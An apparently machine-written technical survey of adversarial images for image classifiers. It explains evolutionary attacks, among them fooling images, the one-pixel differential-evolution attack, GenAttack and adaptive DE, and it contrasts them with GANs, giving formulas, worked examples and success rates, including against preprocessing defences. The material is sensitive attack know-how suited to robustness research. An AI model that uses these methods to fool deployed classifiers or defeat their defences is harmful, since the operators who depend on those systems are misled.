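# Adversarial images made by evolutionary algorithms and by generative adversarial networks: methods, attack strength and visual quality

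## What are adversarial samples, evolutionary algorithms and GANs?

An adversarial sample, or adversarial example, is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, even though a person can still easily recognize it. In image recognition, the standard case is a photograph changed so slightly that it looks like the original, yet the model puts the two in different classes. An evolutionary algorithm can find such an image by repeatedly varying candidate images and selecting among them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other, one of which can learn to produce such images.

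### Classifiers and their errors

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class probabilities. A greyscale image of $h$ by $w$ pixels enters it as a list of $hw$ numbers and a colour image as a list of $3hw$, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes one raw score for each class, and a last step, the softmax function, turns these scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, $F(x)_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $i$ for the image $x$, and the label is the class with the highest probability:

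$$C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$$

A picture of a panda might get 0.92 for "panda" and 0.03 for "gibbon", with the rest spread over other animals. An attacker has to change which of these numbers is the largest.

$C^*(x)$ denotes the correct label of $x$. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for an image $x'$ close to $x$ with $C(x') \neq C^*(x)$, so any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ in advance and needs $C(x') = t$, which is harder. The added difficulty depends on $t$, and Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the most difficult target.

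Some papers define the untargeted case a little differently. *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020), for example, requires the new label to differ from the one the model gave the original image, whether or not that label was right. The two definitions give different results for images that the classifier already gets wrong. If a classifier is 80% accurate, a fifth of the images meet Carlini and Wagner's untargeted condition before any attack, so a fair test starts from images that the classifier labels correctly.

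The name "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that moves an image into a chosen class $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values within the legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the classifier's loss for class $l$, which falls as the probability of that class rises. This worked on every network and image they tried. AlexNet classified every picture in one set as "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

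Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right even though they were hardly readable. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. They describe adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will seldom hit. An attack therefore needs information about where the pockets are, and methods differ mostly in how they get that information.

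Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial samples because they behave largely linearly. Tiny changes to several thousand pixels add up when each one raises the score of a wrong class, whereas random changes mostly cancel out.

Definitions of the term vary. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) also counts inputs that look nothing like a real example but that a classifier labels confidently, such as a pattern of static labelled "cheetah". These inputs have no true class that a person could see, so the definition at the head of this section excludes them. It includes unrestricted adversarial examples, which show a recognisable object and fool the classifier but are not small alterations of any particular original. Often a generator makes them from scratch.

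### How small is a small change?

The change $\delta = x' - x$ is called the perturbation, and attackers normally work under a limit on its size. This size is commonly measured in one of three ways, known as $L_p$ norms. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed. $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

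The measures rank perturbations very differently, as a little arithmetic on a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels shows:

| Change | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 pixels change by 0.4 each | 25 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.1 each | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

A limit on $L_0$ permits a few glaring dots, while a limit on $L_\infty$ permits a faint haze over the whole picture. Papers also report distortion in different units. Szegedy and colleagues average over the pixels before taking the square root, so their distortion of 0.065 on a 784-pixel digit equals an $L_2$ distance of about 1.8. Other papers use pixel values from 0 to 255, where a limit of 8 equals about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

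None of these distances measures what a person sees. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large $L_2$ distance, though nobody would notice the change. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such metric matches human perception perfectly, and they use all three because earlier work did. The small-distance definition is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one.

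### What the attacker can see

With white-box access the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients: for each pixel, which direction of change raises the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method, from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, needs a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y))$$

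Here $\mathcal{L}(x,y)$ is the loss for the correct class $y$. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction makes the correct class less likely. Stronger white-box attacks take many smaller steps.

Black-box access gives the attacker only the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the typical situation as query access, in which the attacker submits inputs, for instance to a classifier hosted by a cloud provider, and gets back labels or confidences. Score-based access returns class probabilities, so an attacker who sees "panda" fall from 0.92 to 0.90 knows that a change to the image helped. With label-only access, the attacker would get "panda" both times and could not tell that the change had helped.

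An attacker can also make adversarial samples against a different model, without using the target, and hope that they fool it too. The extent to which they do is called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues measured it between six small digit classifiers and found error rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Samples made against one two-layer network caused 20.3% errors in a somewhat smaller one, while stronger random noise caused none. Transfer is one reason Carlini and Wagner consider the white-box assumption realistic, since an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model on the target's outputs and attack the substitute with full knowledge of it.

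A query is one input submitted to the attacked model. Papers on black-box attacks count queries because they mainly limit the attacker. A hosted service can charge for each query or cap the number, and thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account may draw attention. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of queries, the size of the perturbation and the attack success rate as the usual measures for image attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attempted images that the model misclassifies as intended within the stated limits. The rate means little without those limits, because an attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon.

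### Evolutionary search

Most attacks on images fit one formula. Given a model $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a set $\Delta$ of permitted perturbations, the attacker wants

$$\delta^\star \in \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ \ell(f(x+\delta), y)$$

that is, the permitted perturbation with the greatest loss $\ell$. White-box methods climb towards it along the gradient. An evolutionary algorithm tries out many candidates, retains the better ones and makes new candidates from them, and for that it needs only a way to score each candidate. The score is called the fitness. Dong and colleagues give a general scheme for such algorithms, which for an image attack comes to roughly this:

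```
P ← N starting perturbations, usually random
compute the fitness of each member of P
repeat until a candidate succeeds or the queries run out:
    parents  ← members of P, the fitter ones more often   (parent selection)
    children ← combinations of parts of two parents       (crossover)
    children ← children with small random changes         (mutation)
    compute the fitness of each child
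    P ← the N fittest among P and the children            (survivor selection)
return the fittest member of P
```

The set P is the population, and one turn of the loop is a generation. Because parents and children compete for the same places, the best score in this version never gets worse between generations. Crossover can combine a useful change in one corner of the image from one perturbation with a useful change elsewhere from another. Mutation introduces changes that no member of the population has yet. Algorithms implement these steps differently. Differential evolution, for example, makes new candidates by adding scaled differences between existing ones, and an evolution strategy samples them from a probability distribution that it adjusts as it goes.

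Under score-based access, a natural fitness function for an untargeted attack is one minus the probability of the correct class, and for a targeted attack it is the probability of the target class. Each evaluation takes one query, so a population of 100 that runs for 50 generations uses 5,100 queries to attack a single image, counting the starting population.

Label-only access removes this guide, because every candidate still classified as "panda" has the same fitness. The label-only attacks in the survey by Dong and colleagues therefore require each candidate to be misclassified and rank candidates by the size of the perturbation. The search can start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move towards the original.

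Evolutionary search is not guaranteed to find an adversarial sample. When a run fails, the attacker cannot tell whether no such sample exists within the limits or the search stopped too early.

### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN solves a different problem, which is how to produce new images that resemble a given collection. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method with two networks. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The space of these input vectors is called the latent space. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection and not from the generator. Training pulls the two in opposite directions:

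$$\min_G \max_D \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images and is high when $D$ rates them as real. The second is an average over generated images and is high when $D$ rates them as fake. If $D$ gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, the sum is $2 \log 0.9$, or about −0.21. If the generated images become so good that $D$ can do no better than give every image 0.5, the sum falls to $2 \log 0.5$, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against an optimal discriminator, and that it occurs only when the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones.

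In practice, training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts $D$ to increase the sum, using a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. The second adjusts $G$ to decrease the sum, using a new batch of random vectors. The gradients for $G$ pass back from the output of $D$ to the pixels, and then to the generator's parameters. Early in training these gradients can almost vanish, because $D$ classifies the crude first images as fake with near certainty, so the original paper recommends training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

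The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that it does not apply to real networks, which have finitely many parameters. A well-known failure is collapse, in which the generator turns many different vectors into the same image.

"Adversarial" means different things in "adversarial sample" and "generative adversarial network", and the two are easy to confuse, partly because Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the paper that named adversarial examples and the one that introduced GANs. Goodfellow explains that GANs are called adversarial because game theory is the natural tool for analysing them, and adds that the discriminator could equally be seen as a teacher that shows the generator how to improve. The discriminator's only task is to tell real images from generated ones, and the training objective includes no separate classifier that identifies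 what an image shows. If a GAN produces a convincing panda and an image classifier labels it "panda", the GAN has worked as intended, and the picture is not an adversarial sample. To get one, an attacker has to involve the classifier, either during training, as in AdvGAN, or afterwards, by searching the latent space for a vector whose image the classifier gets wrong.

Adversarial training, a third use of the word "adversarial", means training a classifier on adversarial samples so that it resists them. It does not require a GAN. Like a GAN's formula, its formula has a minimum and a maximum, but the maximum is taken over altered images rather than the discriminator's parameters, as *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* notes.

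### A search for each image, or one pass through a generator

An evolutionary attack usually starts a new search for each image without reusing anything from earlier searches, so attacking a thousand images takes about a thousand times as much computation as attacking one. The advantage is that each search gets feedback from the attacked model on that specific image and can continue until it succeeds or the budget runs out.

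Training a generator may take hours and many thousands of images, but each new image then needs only a single pass through the network. *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) trains its generator against a classifier that adapts to the attack. The generator then makes adversarial samples for other classifiers of the same family without querying them. However, the single pass does not check whether the image fools the target. If the image fails, the attacker can draw another random vector, but the generator does not correct itself.

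The two approaches can overlap. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) describes attacks that train a generative model on harmless images, locate a normal image in its latent space and search from that point for adversarial images. These attacks use a trained generator but still need a separate search for each image.

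## How does an evolutionary algorithm find an adversarial image?

The loop of selection, crossover and mutation works on any list of numbers. To attack a classifier with it, researchers must decide what the numbers represent, how to score them and when to stop. These choices vary widely. One well-known attack changes a single pixel drastically, while another changes every pixel slightly. The attacks described below date from 2014 to 2023 and targeted the image networks of those years. Evolutionary search has since spread well beyond images, and Dong and colleagues now list prompts, retrieved documents and the action sequences of AI agents among the things it can vary.

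### Evolved images that show nothing

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) was an early use of evolution against deep networks. It evolved images from scratch instead of altering an original, and used the network's confidence in a class as the fitness. It attacked LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it copies one of these images at random, mutates the copy and runs it through the network. If the copy scores higher for any class than that class's current image, it replaces that image. A single run can therefore produce images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a pattern that began under one class can end up under another.

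The group tried two encodings, or ways of representing an image so that it can mutate. The direct encoding stores a separate number for each pixel (three for a colour pixel) and starts from random noise. Each number has a 10% chance of mutating at first, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. The indirect encoding is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Evolution changes this network instead of the pixels. Because the network's units compute functions such as sines and bell curves, the images tend to have stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

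On digits, both encodings reached 99.99% confidence within a few dozen generations. On ImageNet, which was harder, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 classes. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The direct encoding represents a 256 by 256 colour image as 196,608 numbers, and independent changes to them rarely produce a coherent pattern. With the indirect encoding, one mutation of the small network can change the whole picture.

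Nguyen and colleagues hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but evolution mostly produced the features that set a class apart from the others, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball" or blue and orange for "starfish". They call the results fooling images. These show no recognisable object and can lie far from every real image, in a region that the network assigns to a class even though it contains no training pictures. This distinguishes them from adversarial samples, which lie close to a real image, just across the boundary between two classes. The group also made fooling images by following the network's gradient, so the weakness does not depend on evolutionary search.

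### Keeping the original in view

To turn this kind of search into an adversarial attack, the fitness has to reward similarity to an original. In 2016, Vidnerová and Neruda, in *Vulnerability of machine learning models to adversarial examples*, did this with a genetic algorithm, the type of evolutionary algorithm that relies on crossover and mutation. Each member of their population was a complete MNIST digit, written as 784 grey values. For an original $x$, a model $f$ and a desired output $t$, the fitness was

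$$\text{fitness}(I) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|I - x\|_2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f(I) - t\|_2$$

The first term penalises distance from the original digit. The second penalises distance from the output the attacker wants, which here is 1 for "zero" and 0 for every other digit.

To choose a parent, the algorithm draws three members of the population at random and takes the fittest. Crossover exchanges a stretch of pixels between two parents, and mutation adds slight random noise to some of the pixels. With 50 members and 10,000 generations, one attack took about half a million evaluations. Vidnerová and Neruda ran the attack on nine digits against each of several models, trying to get every digit classified as zero.

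The attack succeeded all nine times against a convolutional network, an ordinary multi-layer network, a group of ten such networks and one support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin. It failed all nine times against a linear SVM, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and a radial basis function network, whose units respond mainly to inputs near a stored centre. Vidnerová and Neruda concluded from this that units with a local response protect a model.

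The paper's own figures make that conclusion less certain, at least for the SVMs. The linear SVM has no local units, yet it misclassified most of the images that the algorithm had evolved against a different SVM. By the paper's account, a person would still read those images correctly, though they were noisy. Adversarial images for the linear SVM therefore existed, but the search had not found them. One likely reason is the fitness function. For a digit five, the linear SVM's output was 0.89 for "five" and 0.00 for "zero". On the best evolved image, the output was 0.33 for "five" and 0.02 for "zero", with the rest spread over other digits. The fitness had improved because the distance to the desired output fell from about 1.34 to 1.08, but this was mainly because the classifier had become less sure of "five", and "zero" was hardly more probable than before.

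### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, went to the opposite extreme and allowed only one pixel to change, but its colour could change by any amount. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship.

A candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The search has five dimensions, although the image has 3,072 colour values. There are still about 17 billion possible changes (1,024 positions times 256³ colours), so trying them all is impractical. The attack starts with 400 candidates. It draws their positions uniformly at random from the whole image and their colour values from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127.

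New candidates come from differential evolution (DE). For each child, the algorithm picks three random members $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the population and computes

$$v = a + F(b - c)$$

where the scale factor $F$ is 0.5. Suppose the three are

- $a = (12, 20, 200, 40, 90)$
- $b = (18, 9, 250, 120, 30)$
- $c = (14, 15, 150, 160, 10)$

The difference $b - c$ is $(4, -6, 100, -40, 20)$. Half of it is $(2, -3, 50, -20, 10)$, and adding this to $a$ gives the child $(14, 17, 250, 20, 100)$. Applying the child to the image would turn the pixel in column 14 and row 17 a strong red. Other results may contain fractions or fall outside the legal range, so a program has to round and limit the values.

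The formula in the 2017 paper has a plus sign between $b$ and $c$, which must be a misprint. With a plus, the same three candidates would give a red value of 400, above the maximum of 255. The later paper on five-pixel attacks, *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019), has a minus sign.

The algorithm then compares each of the 400 children with the member of the population that has the same index, to decide which one to keep. Suppose the attacker wants a cat to be classified as a dog, and the existing member is a blue pixel in a corner that gives "dog" a probability of 0.08. A child that gives 0.11 replaces it, while a child that gives 0.06 is discarded. Even an excellent child can therefore replace only one member per generation, so the population stays varied for longer than it would if the best few produced all the offspring.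 The attack does not use crossover, so the child inherits nothing from the member it replaces.

The search runs for at most 100 generations. In the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it stops early if the probability of the target class exceeds 50%. In the untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where the fitness is the probability of the true class and lower is better, it stops early if that probability drops below 5%.

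Su and colleagues tested three convolutional networks, the All Convolutional Network, Network in Network and VGG16. For their main test, they used 500 images per network from a CIFAR-10 set on Kaggle. They ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each of the other classes, and counted the image as an untargeted success if any of the nine worked. They also ran separate untargeted attacks on the original CIFAR-10 test set.

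| Network | DE, Kaggle images | Random pixels, Kaggle images | DE, original CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The last column gives a better measure than the first, whose high rates people often cite. Many Kaggle images contain blur, rotation or stray bad pixels, and the networks were less confident about them. The Kaggle test also included images that the networks already got wrong, and it used the network's own prediction in place of the true label. Su and colleagues kept only the original CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly, and the success rates fell by half or more. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) uses the same DE settings and also counts a success only if the classifier was right before the attack.

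Making the classifier choose one particular wrong class was much harder. Between 3.6% and 6.0% of these targeted attacks on the original images succeeded, although they ran with only 300 candidates and 50 generations. Similar classes were easier to confuse, so changing one pixel could often make the classifier label a cat as a dog but hardly ever as a car.

The random-pixel column shows how much evolution contributed. Evolution raised the success rate fourfold for VGG16, but by less than half for the All Convolutional Network. It is unclear how fair the comparison was, because Su and colleagues describe 100 random changes per image but also report 80,000 evaluations for both methods. If random search had only 100 tries, DE had far more evaluations, and single pixels that could flip the label were very common in the Kaggle images.

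On ImageNet, the attack changed the label that a version of AlexNet gave to 16.04% of 150 photographs, at a resolution of 227 by 227 pixels. The search budget was the same as for CIFAR-10, although the images have about 50 times as many positions. The wrong class that the network chose had an average probability of only 22.91%, which is consistent with a fitness function that lowers the probability of the true class without raising that of any particular other class. Successful attacks took an average of between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations for the three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 for AlexNet.

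### GenAttack

A genetic algorithm can also spread a small change over the whole image. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) presents a targeted attack that keeps every pixel value within a fixed distance $\delta_{\max}$ of the original (an $L_\infty$ limit). The attack starts with a population of copies of the original, each with random noise inside that limit. The population had only six members in the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

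The fitness of a candidate $x$ for the target class $t$ compares the probability of the target with that of all other classes together:

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \log f(x)_t - \log \sum_{c \neq t} f(x)_c$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum is $1 - f(x)_t$. This fitness therefore ranks candidates in the same order as the target's probability alone would, but it spaces them differently. At the start of an attack, the target's probability might be 0.001 for one candidate and 0.002 for another. These probabilities differ by only 0.001, but the logarithmic scores differ by 0.69.

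The spacing matters because GenAttack selects parents by dividing the fitness values by a constant called the temperature and applying the softmax function to get selection probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the candidate at 0.002 is twice as likely to become a parent as the one at 0.001. With raw probabilities as fitness values, it would be only 0.1% more likely, and selection would be close to random until the attack was well under way.

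Each generation then goes through these steps:

1. The fittest member passes into the next generation unchanged. If the classifier already puts it in the target class, the attack ends.
2. For each remaining place, the algorithm draws two parents according to the selection probabilities.
3. Crossover builds a child by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other.
4. Mutation picks each value with probability $\rho$ and adds a random amount between $-\alpha\delta_{\max}$ and $\alpha\delta_{\max}$.
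5. Clipping returns any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest limit.

With $\delta_{\max} = 0.05$, for example, a pixel whose original value is 0.60 may range from 0.55 to 0.65. If a child has 0.64 at that pixel and mutation adds 0.02, clipping reduces the result from 0.66 to 0.65.

Crossover should take more values from the fitter parent, but the printed formula can favour the less fit one. It sets the first parent's share to its fitness divided by the sum of both fitnesses. The logarithmic fitness is negative whenever the target's probability is below one half, as it normally is during an attack. If the better parent has a fitness of −2 and the worse one −6, the better parent's share is only 0.25. Using the selection probabilities from the softmax step avoids this because they are always positive, and the paper's wording suggests that Alzantot and colleagues meant these.

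The attack on ImageNet has two refinements. The first is to search for the noise on a coarser grid and enlarge it to the size of the photograph, so that each number in the search changes several neighbouring pixels. The second is to shrink the mutations when progress stalls. The mutation probability $\rho$ starts at 0.5 and the range $\alpha$ at 0.4, and both fall by a tenth whenever the best fitness has not improved for 100 generations, down to minimums of 0.1 and 0.15. Together, the refinements cut the median number of queries on ImageNet from 97,493 to 11,081.

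Alzantot and colleagues mainly compared their attack with ZOO, a black-box attack that estimates the classifier's gradient by changing one image value at a time and observing the output. Their ImageNet classifier was Inception-v3. At its input resolution, estimating the full gradient for one photograph would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO estimates only a few coordinates at each step. The test used correctly classified images, 1,000 from MNIST, 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, with a random target for each. Their reported query counts are medians over successful attacks only.

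| Classifier | Limit $\delta_{\max}$ | GenAttack success | GenAttack queries | ZOO success | ZOO queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| ImageNet, defended Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 | 6% | 3,584,623 |

With a population of six, 804 queries amount to about 134 generations. The limit for MNIST is high, since it allows a black background pixel to turn 30% grey.

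The comparison with ZOO overstates the benefit of evolution itself, because ZOO also works to reduce the $L_2$ distance, while GenAttack stops at the first success inside its limit. Two other attacks from the same period estimated gradients with fewer queries than ZOO. Against Inception-v3, they needed 13,099 and 14,737 queries to reach the first success. GenAttack needed 11,081, which is 15% and 25% fewer. That is still a good result for a method that doesn't estimate gradients, but it is far smaller than the factor of more than 200 in the comparison with ZOO.

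### GenAttack against defended classifiers

The defended model in the last row of the table was trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial samples made against other networks to the training data. In 2018 this was a leading defence against transferred samples. GenAttack queries the defended model directly, so it does not rely on transfer. The defence roughly doubled the median number of queries and lowered GenAttack's success rate from 100% to 95%.

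Other defences alter the image before the classifier receives it. Reducing the bit depth rounds colours to fewer levels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. Both make gradients useless, because a tiny change to one pixel usually disappears in the rounding. GenAttack changes many values at once by larger amounts, and some of these changes survive. On ImageNet, it succeeded in 95% of attacks against bit-depth reduction and 89% against JPEG compression, compared with 8% and 0% for ZOO. However, Alzantot and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.05 to 0.15 for JPEG, so the 89% is not directly comparable with the results at 0.05.

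A third defence, total variance minimisation, was a greater obstacle because it randomly drops half of the pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. The same image therefore gets a different score each time, and a good candidate can score badly by chance. To get a reliable fitness, Alzantot and colleagues scored each candidate 32 times and took the average. They counted a success only if the classifier chose the target class three times in a row. The attack succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images, again at a limit of 0.15, and the median success took 5,888 evaluations of 32 queries each, or about 188,000 queries. If the classifier was not retrained, the defence also reduced its accuracy on unaltered images from 80% to 40%.

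### What the settings change

**Fitness.** An evolutionary algorithm optimises exactly what the score measures. The one-pixel fitness has no penalty for a glaring colour, and the successful pixels in the Kaggle tests differed from the originals by 123 to 145 levels per colour channel on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. For their five-pixel attack, Su, Vargas and Sakurai added such a penalty:

$$\text{fitness} = 0.25\,P_{\text{true}} + 0.75\,C$$

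A lower score is better. $P_{\text{true}}$ is the probability of the true class, and $C$ measures the change in colour. With the colour penalty, attacks on the All Convolutional Network changed each altered pixel by an average of about 25 levels per channel, and 72% of them succeeded. The weights are uneven because Su and colleagues found that the true class's probability is much easier to lower than the distortion. When they gave the probability more weight, the distortion rose drastically. Multi-objective algorithms avoid fixed weights by scoring the two goals separately.

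**Population size.** A larger population explores more but gets through fewer generations for the same number of queries. When Alzantot and colleagues tried several sizes on 20 images, larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total, so they chose six for GenAttack as a compromise. The one-pixel attack, which uses DE, had a population of 400. Much of this difference is probably due to how the two algorithms generate new candidates. GenAttack's mutations are random, so they work even if all six members are identical. DE sets the direction and length of its steps from the differences between members, so it needs a varied population to produce varied steps.

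**Step size.** In DE, $F$ controls how far a child lands from its starting point. In the example above, $F = 0.1$ would move the pixel by at most one position and change its red value by only 10, so the child would stay close to candidate $a$. With $F = 0.9$, the pixel would move about four columns and five rows, and its red value would reach the maximum. When Su and colleagues changed five pixels to attack the All Convolutional Network, raising $F$ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate from 70.6% to 72.0% and the average colour change from 20 to 26 levels. No single value of $F$ was best for every network. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the success rate on VGG16 from 56.5% to 61.3%, but reduced it on AlexNet from 31.9% to 26.7%.

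Crossover made almost no difference in the same experiments. Su and colleagues let children inherit either the positions or the colours of the candidates they competed with, and the success rate stayed between about 71% and 72%. They suggest that a damaging position and colour work only in combination, so changing either one destroys the effect.

**Premature convergence** occurs when a population becomes nearly uniform before it has found an adversarial image. It is hard to escape in DE. If all 400 candidates change the pixel in column 14 and row 17, the position part of $b - c$ is zero for every $b$ and $c$, so no child will ever test another pixel. A large $F$ and random parents delay convergence, but they also make it harder to refine a promising candidate. An obvious remedy is to search widely at first and narrow the search later.

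Lin, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Image Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Adaptive Parameter Adjustable Differential Evolution*, built this schedule into the one-pixel attack. They kept its population of 400 and its limit of 100 generations but spread the starting candidates more evenly over the search space. Each child gets its own $F$, drawn from a narrow normal distribution whose mean begins at 1. After each generation the mean shifts towards the values of $F$ that produced successful children, and a further term lowers it as the run goes on. The shift uses the Lehmer mean, the sum of the squares divided by the sum, which favours larger values and so keeps the steps from shrinking too soon. If the successful values are 0.4 and 0.8, for example, their ordinary mean is 0.60 but their Lehmer mean is 0.67. The crossover rate starts at 0.9 and declines in a similar way.

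The rule for making children changes over time too. Lin and colleagues compute one new candidate from a random member, as in the original attack, and another from the best member found so far:

$$v_{\text{rand}} = a + F(b - c), \qquad v_{\text{best}} = x_{\text{best}} + F(d - e)$$

Here $d$ and $e$ are two more random members. In generation $g$ of $G$ they blend the two:

$$v = \left(1 - \tfrac{g}{G}\right) v_{\text{rand}} + \tfrac{g}{G}\, v_{\text{best}}$$

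In generation 20 of 100, the random part has a weight of 80%. By generation 90, its weight has fallen to 10%, and the children cluster around the best candidate. If they clustered like this from the start, the population would soon converge on the first reasonably good pixel.

Lin and colleagues report these success rates for untargeted attacks on ResNet, a deeper network than the three in the original study, using CIFAR-10 images that ResNet had classified correctly. The other algorithms compared are JADE, an earlier adaptive form of DE; particle swarm optimisation, which moves candidates towards the best points found so far; and CMA-ES, an evolution strategy.

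| Algorithm | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive DE of Lin and colleagues | 40% | 71% | 84% |
| JADE | 32.5% | 77.5% | not given |
| Particle swarm | 31% | 59% | 65% |
| CMA-ES | 12% | 52% | 73% |

The adaptive method did best with one pixel and with five, but JADE did better with three. JADE also adapts its parameters during the run, so the results in the table support adaptation in general more than Lin and colleagues' schedule. On MNIST, the success rate with one pixel was only 4% for ResNet and 10% for VGG16, but with five pixels it rose to 60% and 56%.

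Lin and colleagues report higher success rates in most cases than the original one-pixel attack and its extensions to three and five pixels, with an average gain of about 16 percentage points for targeted attacks. They changed the starting population, the step size, the crossover and the rule for making children together, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one change. Crossover's contribution is especially doubtful because it had little effect in the five-pixel experiments of 2019. The samples also seem to have been small. Nearly all of the targeted success rates are multiples of 1/90, as they would be with one image from each of the ten classes and nine targets per image. With 90 attacks, a difference of 10 percentage points would amount to nine attacks.

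## How do evolutionary attacks cope with large images and few queries?

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An attack that may change the whole image has to choose every one of them. Testing how the classifier responds to each value separately would take more than 150,000 queries, but studies of black-box attacks often allow only 10,000 per image. An evolutionary attack with a population of 100 would reach that limit in 100 generations.

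Random changes also become less useful as the number of values grows. In 150,528 dimensions, a small step in a random direction typically changes the fitness by only about 0.2% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, compared with about 1.4% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020) calls this the curse of dimensionality and notes that the one-pixel attack avoids it by changing only one pixel. Attacks that alter the whole picture can get more information from each query or search a smaller space, and most do both.

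### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy (ES) usually draws its candidates from a normal distribution. The simplest version, the (1+1)-ES, adds random noise to the current perturbation (the parent) to make a new one (the child), scores the child with one query to the classifier and keeps the better of the two. Under the common one-fifth rule, the noise grows if more than a fifth of recent children beat their parents and shrinks if fewer do.

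Natural evolution strategies (NES) also use the size of the scores. They try to raise the average fitness of images scattered around a centre $\mu$. With $N$ random noise patterns $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ and a noise scale $\sigma$, the gradient of this average is approximately

$$\nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}[f(\mu + \sigma\xi)] \approx \frac{1}{\sigma N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(\mu + \sigma \xi_n)\, \xi_n$$

The attack weights each pattern by the fitness it produced. Attacks usually draw the patterns in pairs, $\xi$ and $-\xi$. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.001, adding a pattern gives a fitness of −2.300, and subtracting it gives −2.304. The pair then contributes (0.004 / 0.002) ξ = 2ξ, which pushes the image towards the pattern. If both gave the same fitness, they would cancel out.

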